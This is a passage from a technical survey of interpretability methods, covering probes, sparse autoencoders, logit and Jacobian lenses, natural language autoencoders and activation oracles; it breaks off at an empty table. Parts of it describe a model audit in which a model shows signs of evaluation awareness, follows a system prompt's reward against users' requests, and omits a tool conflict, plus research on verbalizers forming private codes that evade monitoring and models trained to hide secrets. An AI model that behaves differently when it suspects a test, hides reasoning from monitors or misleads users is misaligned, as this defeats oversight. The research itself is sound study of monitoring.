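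They also tested whether the methods could distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. This probe is trained on number comparisons instead of the command sequences, so the imbalance can't affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data. It is remarkable that the probe can detect malicious commands at all, but the dataset may offer a shortcut, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

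**Unanswerable questions.** The last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the solutions and middling scores to the value judgments. Canavan and colleagues measured this by relative confidence, the share of the variance in a half-and-half mixture that comes from variation among the mathematics scores:

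relative confidence = ½Var(M) / Var(all scores)

where M is the set of mathematics scores. If the solutions score 1 or −1 equally often and all value judgments score 0, the result is 0.5/0.5 = 1. If the value judgments also score 1 or −1 equally often, it is 0.5/1 = 0.5.

Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Bootstrapped prompting ranked the solutions well but was overconfident about the value judgments. CCS separated the mathematics from the politics, again the most obvious contrast in the data.

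## Sparse autoencoders: finding features before naming them

Like contrast-consistent search, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it learns thousands of directions at once instead of one and doesn't need contrast pairs. The method is a response to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Three features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues' toy network fitted five features into two dimensions. Three are enough to show how this works and where it fails. Suppose their directions are 120 degrees apart:

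a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the active features' directions, and projecting it onto a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. Projecting one feature's direction onto another's gives −0.5, so each active feature lowers the other two readings by half its strength.

| Active features | Readings for 1, 2 and 3 | With negatives set to 0 |
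|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is active, we read it correctly as 1 once we discard the negative numbers. If two are active, we read each as 0.5. If three are active, they cancel out, and the activation is the same as if none were active. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

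If at most two features are active, the activation in the second row, (0.5, 0.87), can only be a₁ + a₂, so a search through the possible combinations finds both strengths exactly. No linear probe can recover the strengths for every pair of features. To read feature 1 without interference, the probe's weights would have to be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

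*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls these two properties linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can read the features back). Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear search needs on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions to recover them, whereas linear probes need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 920 and 20,000 dimensions, while a typical model has about 4,000. Both formulas omit constant factors, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a feature could be present as a direction and still be hard to read with a linear probe.

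### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list f of feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, with length 1, and the b's are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

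loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the total strength of the features, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Without the penalty, the problem has no unique answer. For the three directions above, the strengths (1, 0, 0) rebuild the activation a₁ perfectly, but so do (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the three directions add up to zero. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first list and 0.25 for the second, so the sparse list has the lower loss. The penalty also makes every feature look a little weaker than it is. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95.

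Researchers have since developed other ways to enforce sparsity:

| Variant | What it does |
|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k strongest features for each activation |
| BatchTopK | applies the limit to a whole batch, so that some activations can use more features than others |
| JumpReLU | sets a feature to 0 unless it exceeds a learned threshold |
| Matryoshka | must also rebuild the activation from the first few features alone, which pushes general concepts to the front of the list |
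| Matching pursuit | picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next |

All but the last use an encoder with a single linear step, so each feature works much like a linear probe whose label nobody knows yet. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) take this view in *Steering LLMs?*. The single linear step also gives the encoder some of a linear probe's limitations. To give feature 1 a strength of 1 whether or not feature 2 or 3 is active, the encoder would again need weights at right angles to both.

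### Anthropic's one-layer model

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested the method at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 512 feed-forward neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on eight billion activations from these neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features, and focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features.

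One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 98% where the feature is strongly active and 25% where it is barely active. The feature also misses some Arabic. In the team's examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the definite article, while a second Arabic feature was active there.

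No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the team trained a second transformer from a different random start and fitted a new autoencoder to it, they found another Arabic feature, whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's.

They then removed a feature by running a text through the model as far as the feed-forward layer, subtracting the feature's contribution, and letting the model finish. Removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. To add a feature, they held it at a high value while the model generated text, and the text matched the feature's description. An autoencoder's training doesn't involve what the rest of the model does with the activations, so sensible effects on the output are independent evidence that the model uses the feature.

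Bricken and colleagues say they chose these examples because they were easy to analyse. They used three tests to find out how interpretable the other features were.

In the first, one of the team scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, since a neuron that responds to several things can look consistent in its strongest examples alone. A score of 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis, and scores above 8 meant a feature was quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

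The second test automated the labelling. Anthropic's language model Claude read examples of text on which a feature was active and wrote a description. Claude then received only the description and predicted how active the feature would be on new tokens. The label's score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual strengths, over 540 tokens for each feature. Features scored significantly higher than neurons. (Later methods ask a model to put a whole activation into sentences, instead of one feature.)

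In the third test, Claude used the same description to judge which tokens the feature makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

These averages leave out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were never or almost never active. The descriptions also fitted strong activations better than weak ones, so a feature with a convincing label may still respond faintly to other things. A dictionary can also be interpretable but incomplete. When the team replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from the feed-forward layer. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%, but it had 32 times as many features to interpret.

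In a one-layer model, features affect the output almost linearly, which makes both the features and their effects easier to find than in a deep one. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. Jørgensen and Hansen describe how that team edited a feature. They computed what the autoencoder failed to rebuild, set the strength of feature i to a chosen value α, decoded the edited list, and added the missing part back:

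h′ = ĥ(edited) + (h − ĥ)

The two reconstructions differ only in feature i, so this simplifies to

h′ = h + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. The edit is thus the same kind of addition that Nanda and colleagues used to change the owner of an Othello disc. Only the source of the direction differs.

### Autoencoders against labelled probes

A researcher can also build a probe from an autoencoder by picking the few features that best separate two labelled classes and fitting a logistic regression to their activation strengths. If one feature already matches the concept, there is very little left to learn. Ordinary probes struggle when examples are scarce, one class is rare, or some labels are wrong, and a probe built this way ought to have an advantage in those cases.

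*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found no consistent advantage for autoencoder probes over the baselines. Autoencoder probes won on some datasets, but with enough datasets that will happen by chance. A fairer test is whether adding autoencoders helps a researcher who already has several ordinary methods, and Kantamneni and colleagues couldn't design a combination that consistently did better than the ordinary methods alone. Simple baselines also achieved similar results in three uses where autoencoders had at first looked promising: detecting spurious correlations, identifying poor-quality datasets, and probing several tokens at once.

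In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called these results "substantially more negative" than the ones they had posted a few months earlier. Google DeepMind also reported negative results in 2025, and parts of the field began judging interpretability by its practical uses.

A commenter on the *Takeaways* post objected that the test used only one layer. A concept might correspond to a few clean features at some other layer. A probe on raw activations can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weak clues, which a probe restricted to a few features can't do. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it would make a big difference.

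Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to say why an autoencoder underperforms. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses artificial activations generated from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies, like golden retriever, dog and animal. Every feature is a direction by construction, so the linear representation hypothesis is true of this data.

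They scored each autoencoder feature as a detector of the closest true feature, using F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the detector is right when it fires) and recall (how many of the true occurrences it catches). The best autoencoders, Matryoshka autoencoders, reached about 0.88, while logistic regression with labels averaged 0.974. Allowing the autoencoders more active features raised recall but lowered precision, so no setting closed the gap.

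The two figures aren't quite comparable, because each probe received labels for one of the 4,096 most frequent features, while the autoencoders received none and the benchmark matched them to the features they came closest to. An F1 of 0.88 is not bad without labels, but a probe is the better detector for anyone who has them. The autoencoders also had only 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, which encourages them to merge features that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made them too small on purpose because they believe real dictionaries also have fewer entries than a language model has features. The results rule out nonlinear features as the cause of the errors here, but they don't fully separate the effect of a poor training method from that of having too few entries.

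The benchmark is better evidence against using reconstruction as a measure of quality. Matching pursuit reconstructed the activations most accurately but was poor at finding the true features. Its features got worse as superposition increased, even though its reconstructions improved. Matryoshka autoencoders found good features but reconstructed the activations poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that the same happens on SAEBench, which tests autoencoders trained on real language models. Its tasks include detecting concepts and explaining features automatically, but its scores vary so much between runs that it can't reliably detect small improvements.

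### A bad encoder or a bad dictionary?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues accept that autoencoders do no better than linear probes, but blame the autoencoder rather than the idea of sparse features. In their artificial data, some combinations of features never occur during training. For example, feature 1 might occur with 2, and 2 with 3, but 1 never occurs with 3. A classifier trained to detect feature 1 can then succeed in training by relying partly on feature 2, but fail when feature 1 appears with 3.

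Searching for the sparsest combination separately for each activation, with the true dictionary supplied, gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations even with 10,000 features, so the problem is solvable in principle. When the same kind of search also had to learn its dictionary, it still beat a linear probe at up to 500 features (92% against 83%) but fell behind with more. Autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any size.

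To test whether the autoencoder's encoder or dictionary was at fault, the team kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with the search. This barely helped, because many of the dictionary's learned directions were wrong and a better encoder can't correct them.

They then ran the learned dictionary with search on activations from two language models, using eight text-classification datasets. These are the average accuracies, in per cent:

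| Model | Dictionary with search | Sparse autoencoder | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

The search performed best in both models, but it beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 points, a small gain for solving a separate optimisation problem for every activation. The larger gains in the artificial data came from new combinations of features, and no public dataset of natural text tests such combinations.

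In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had considered stronger search methods but worried that they might be too strong. A language model's own layers apply a linear map and a simple nonlinearity, much as an autoencoder's encoder does, so a search that runs for many steps could recover features that those layers cannot extract. This matters to researchers who want to learn which features the model uses, though not to those who only want to classify texts.

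### Do the features belong to the model?

An autoencoder will produce a dictionary of features for any set of activations, and some of those features may reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts like computer code, and the team couldn't interpret them.

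So training does add something. But a feature for the token "file" is easy to describe, and its activity is easy to predict from the description, so it would score well in an automated labelling test even though it comes from a scrambled network. A high label score is therefore weak evidence by itself. The comparison with the scrambled network also relied on people reading through the features rather than on a measured difference.

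A second check is to train the autoencoder again with different random starting weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that two such dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features. The Arabic script feature reappeared even in a second transformer, but it was apparently not typical.

Delisle and Tan found that the features that matter most to the model were less likely than randomly chosen ones to reappear in another run. They measured importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when a feature was set to zero, and counted a feature as shared if the other run's dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Results were similar in four other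 models.

The cause is that transformers produce enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values affect where attention goes. As a result, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation in the activations lies along a single direction in the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied. An autoencoder has to reconstruct this direction accurately, and it can do so in many ways.

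Suppose the dominant direction is the first coordinate and the activation is (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 10 reconstructs it. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so a limit of 64 doesn't favor either solution, and each run may settle on a different set. If we remove one of the two features, the reconstruction becomes (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75). The second coordinate, which should be 0 and may carry ordinary content, is now wrong. The removed feature therefore looks very important, though in that coordinate it only cancelled the other feature's error. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature that lay outside the dominant direction caused 88–100% of the damage.

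An L1 penalty does distinguish between the two solutions, since the strengths add up to 10 in one case and 12.5 in the other. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. For plain L1 autoencoders, the kind Bricken and colleagues used, the share was 95–100% in all eight models tested. The newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, which many researchers now prefer, had the problem in every model where one direction dominated.

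Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction, the share of variance explained. If 99% of the variance lies along one direction, an autoencoder that reconstructs this direction perfectly but explains only half of the remaining variance will still explain 99.5% of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

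To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. With an existing dictionary, a researcher can instead exclude from the ranking any features that partly align with the dominant direction. They tested such a ranking by editing features to switch whether a sentence continues with "is" or "are". Editing five of the top 50 features never made the switch cleanly in either model under the old ranking, but under the new one it did so in 9% of cases in GPT-2 and 32% in Pythia-1.4B.

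Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44–68% of features reappeared, with or without the remedy. Massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unreliable, but not the general instability. Delisle and Tan also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features often fail to reappear while the subspaces they span mostly do. Two dictionaries may therefore describe the same part of the activation space with different directions. In that case the information is in the model, but its division into features comes at least partly from the dictionary's training run. This is a problem for anyone who wants to treat each feature as a unit the model computes with.

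### Discovery and steering

The main advantage of autoencoders is that they can find features nobody has thought to look for. Comparisons with supervised probes can't measure this because they all start from named concepts. Bricken and colleagues expected to find one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, because they had seen a neuron for it in an earlier model. They found three, including one that responds to single digits within such strings and relies on how the tokenizer splits them. In a larger dictionary, more than a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. Researchers would be unlikely to prepare labels for those in advance.

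Once an autoencoder has suggested a concept, a researcher can collect labelled examples and train an ordinary probe, which will usually detect the concept at least as well. Autoencoders can also help explain a supervised probe. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, used them to split a truth probe's score into features. It matters less for discovery that dictionaries vary between runs, since a concept found in only one run can still be real. But a concept's absence from a dictionary doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

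Steering, which means adding a feature to change what a model writes, is more disputed. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a steering benchmark, *AxBench*, and concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. A language model scores each steered text 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the user's instruction, and on including the target concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

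Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the features' poor results on AxBench came from their labels, which language models had written, rather than from the features themselves. To get better labels, they compared each feature's activity with the tags that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had put on their own posts, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They labeled a feature "baseball", for example, if it was active mostly in posts with that tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used the same strength for all of them.

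With these changes, autoencoder features in Gemma 2 9B came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on several of the forums. Prompting the model to mention the concept still worked better. The comparison with LoRA is not exact, because its score comes from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts may also be easier, since prompting scored higher with the new labels than with the old ones. But easier concepts alone don't explain why the gap between features and prompts nearly closed on the score for including the concept.

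Their pipeline included a filter for features that strongly affect the output. Removing it made only a modest difference, so features chosen purely because they matched a tag mostly had the expected effect on the text. These features worked better than Kazei's correctness direction, which predicted Qwen's errors but did little to change them. However, choosing them depended on human labels, which the autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is mainly useful in research, as a way to confirm that a feature's label is right.

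## Reading activations as words: lenses and natural language autoencoders

Some methods turn an activation into words directly, without the separate labelling step that a sparse autoencoder's features need. The simplest of these methods reuse the model's own output layer. More recent ones use a second language model trained to describe an activation in sentences.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

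A transformer normally applies its output layer once, to the final activation. In 2020 a blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed applying it to the activation h at an earlier layer as well:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

U is the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token, and norm is the rescaling that the model applies just before it. The method requires no training. ("Logits" are the token scores before softmax.)

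In a toy model with two numbers per activation, three tokens and no rescaling, the rows of U are (1, 0) for "spider", (0, 1) for "eight" and (−1, −1) for "the". An activation of (3, 1) gives scores of 3, 1 and −4, so the probabilities are 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, and the lens's top token is "spider".

This can work because the final activation is h plus everything the later layers add to the residual stream. The lens ignores these additions. Near the end of the model, the remaining layers add little, so the error is small. In early layers, the ignored additions are large, and the model may also store the same information in different coordinates. Suppose an early layer stores "spider" as (1, 3), and later layers add (2, −2) to produce (3, 1). The logit lens would read the early activation as "eight", with a probability of 0.88.

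The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Ah + b))

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to bring the lens's probabilities close to the model's final ones, while the model stays frozen. In the toy model, a matrix that swaps the two coordinates would fix the early reading. But a lens trained to predict the output can hide the steps that lead to it. If activations for "spider" usually lead to the output "eight", a matrix that turns "spider" into "eight" has a lower loss than one that reveals "spider". Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, and they considered it less useful than the logit lens for following a computation.

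### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, correct for the change of coordinates by measuring how an activation affects the final layer. If we change one coordinate of h slightly and let the model finish, every coordinate of the final activation may change a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, and the lens uses its average:

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

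Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(Jh))

Here l is the layer, t is the position of the activation, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers such pairs of positions in a thousand prompts. Because it includes later positions, a high score means the activation tends to make the model produce that word at some point, not necessarily next. Averaging over prompts reduces effects that depend on one context.

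The logit lens is the special case in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged. In the toy model, the later layers swap the coordinates, so J swaps them too, and a lens using this J correctly reads (1, 3) as "spider". The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to follow an activation, whereas J measures the effects of small changes to the activation.

In the Claude models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the Jacobian and logit lenses agree closely in the last several layers. The Jacobian lens also gives readable words in some earlier layers where the logit lens doesn't, but not in roughly the first third of the model. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the ranking first, then 42, then 49.

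To test whether the model uses such intermediate steps, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The team then exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the activations. Each token's direction is its row of the matrix UJ. If V has the directions for the two words as its columns, the edit is

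c = V⁺h, h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the strengths of the two words, and c′ holds the same two numbers in reverse order. With directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 0, 2) becomes (0, 3, 2), and everything unrelated to the two words stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Similar swaps on 50 prompts, each with a random replacement from the same category, produced the answer matching the replacement 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results could also arise if the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8", so the team also swapped the answers' directions. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model identifies the animal before the number of legs.

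The lens directions also matter more than their size suggests. For each intermediate step, the team built a difference-of-means probe and split its direction into a lens part, which combined at most 25 lens directions, and a remainder. The lens part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it on 28%, or on 6% when the team held the lens part fixed. So most of the probe's direction had little effect of its own on the model's next step, even though the probe represented the right concept.

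Whether the model uses a word that appears in the lens depends on the task. When Sonnet read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in that language from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model kept writing in Spanish despite the swap. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width although no numbers appeared in the lens. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Concepts that take several tokens to write don't have a lens direction.

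### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations with short texts instead of lists of single words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, with a text in place of the list of feature strengths.

The first half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation, suitably scaled, takes the place of one special token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a text z of four or five short passages. The second half, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads only z, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ of the original. With all activations scaled to length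 1, the two halves train together to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖h − ĥ‖² as its reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with above-average rewards for the group more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the one with error 0.3 becomes more likely and the one with error 0.5 less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from moving too far from where it started.

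A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so both halves of the autoencoder were first trained on written examples. To produce these, Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and listed what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. This initial training gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

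The loss does not require z to be true or even readable. The two halves could learn a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Some explanations did quote the input, but none could copy all of it, because each had fewer than 500 tokens and the activations came from longer texts.

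The team also tested the explanations in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation would contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little, as when the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification test. As the team points out, a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing one NLA with another.

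Training an NLA for longer doesn't always improve its explanations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and found that results on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a book was written or which technique the model might have used on a mathematics problem. Evidently, the details that help reconstruct an activation are not always the ones an investigator wants.

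### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt gave any obvious cue. The prompt later mentioned vodka, but replacing it with champagne didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data, so the diagnosis didn't rest on the NLA explanations alone.

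In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features affect an output, supported this.

An NLA can also be used to edit activations. Opus 4.6 completed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyme on "rabbit", and explanations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference Δ to the activation:

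h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6.

In a second example, a system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave even numbers to users who had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced more odd answers than a random edit did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so this result is less open to the objection that adding "mouse" simply makes the model write "mouse". However, the behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

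The audit also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model represents its situation as a test. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation pointed to a test. Anthropic's research summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% on ordinary user conversations.

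These percentages don't measure how strongly the model represents the situation as a test, and they depend on the choice of 50 tokens. On a blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, but this also removes clues from which a verbalizer could infer a test by itself. The team also kept the prompts the same and changed the activations, which is more telling. The rate rose when they added a direction for "this is a test" and fell when they subtracted it.

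### Explanations that describe things that aren't there

NLA explanations often contain invented details. One explanation for the carrot rhyme quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appear nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in explanations with the input. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about names or quotations. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

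Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction is the wrong test, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it incorrectly. If changing "red" to "blue" in an explanation doesn't change the reconstruction, training does not favour the true colour.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how often this happens in a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. Its explanations had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, because a related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing left the score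 largely intact and hiding the content words destroyed it, so the score seems to depend mostly on the general meaning of the text.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one NLA's reconstructor to judge explanations. It ranked the right explanation above explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the right explanation above a copy with one claim changed to a false one only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï also had to treat the verbalizer's text as true, although such texts contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false descriptions.

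NLAs can also develop private codes. In small synthetic experiments where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, all five standard training runs produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. A reconstructor trained separately mostly ignored that wording but still responded to true claims. The larger NLAs have passed paraphrasing tests, so the training objective carries a risk that has not so far been shown to affect the NLAs in use.

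Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward from a language model that checked the explanations against the text. They used this reward only for the last 50 training steps, because using it for longer made the explanations vague. The checker can judge only claims about the text. It is harder to find out whether claims about the model's reasoning also become more accurate, and those are the claims people want an NLA for.

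### Activation oracles

Users can't ask an NLA questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about activations, building on LatentQA, a task that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024. In one kind of training example, an assistant is instructed to talk like a pirate, and the oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question about the assistant's tone. In others, the oracle has to say whether a review is positive or a statement is true, or produce up to 20 tokens from before or after the activations. The training set contained about a million examples.

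Each activation v enters the oracle at a placeholder token, after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

where h is the oracle's own activation at that token. The scaling gives v the same length as h, whichever layer v came from.

Oracles are supervised, since most of their training uses questions with known answers, but they can also be useful for other questions. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without outputting it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. On instructions hidden in a code, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Simpler methods that used only the models' outputs did better on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

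A question can also suggest its own answer. An oracle asked whether a model represents a user as Russian can guess "yes", whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points, though they had trained the oracles on only one narrow set of questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that current oracles also give invented or vague answers, and proposes better training conversations and activations from several layers as partial remedies.

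### Where the words come from

A linear probe is trained only on its labeled examples, but a verbalizer is a language model and can also use facts from its own training. Suppose it receives an activation from a text about the United States and answers that the currency is the dollar. The activation may contain that fact, or it may contain only "United States" and the verbalizer may have added the currency.

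Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on two older methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an untrained model, while latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the model on LatentQA first. As a control, the same kind of model received only the original text and the question. These are the average accuracies on six kinds of factual question:

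| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
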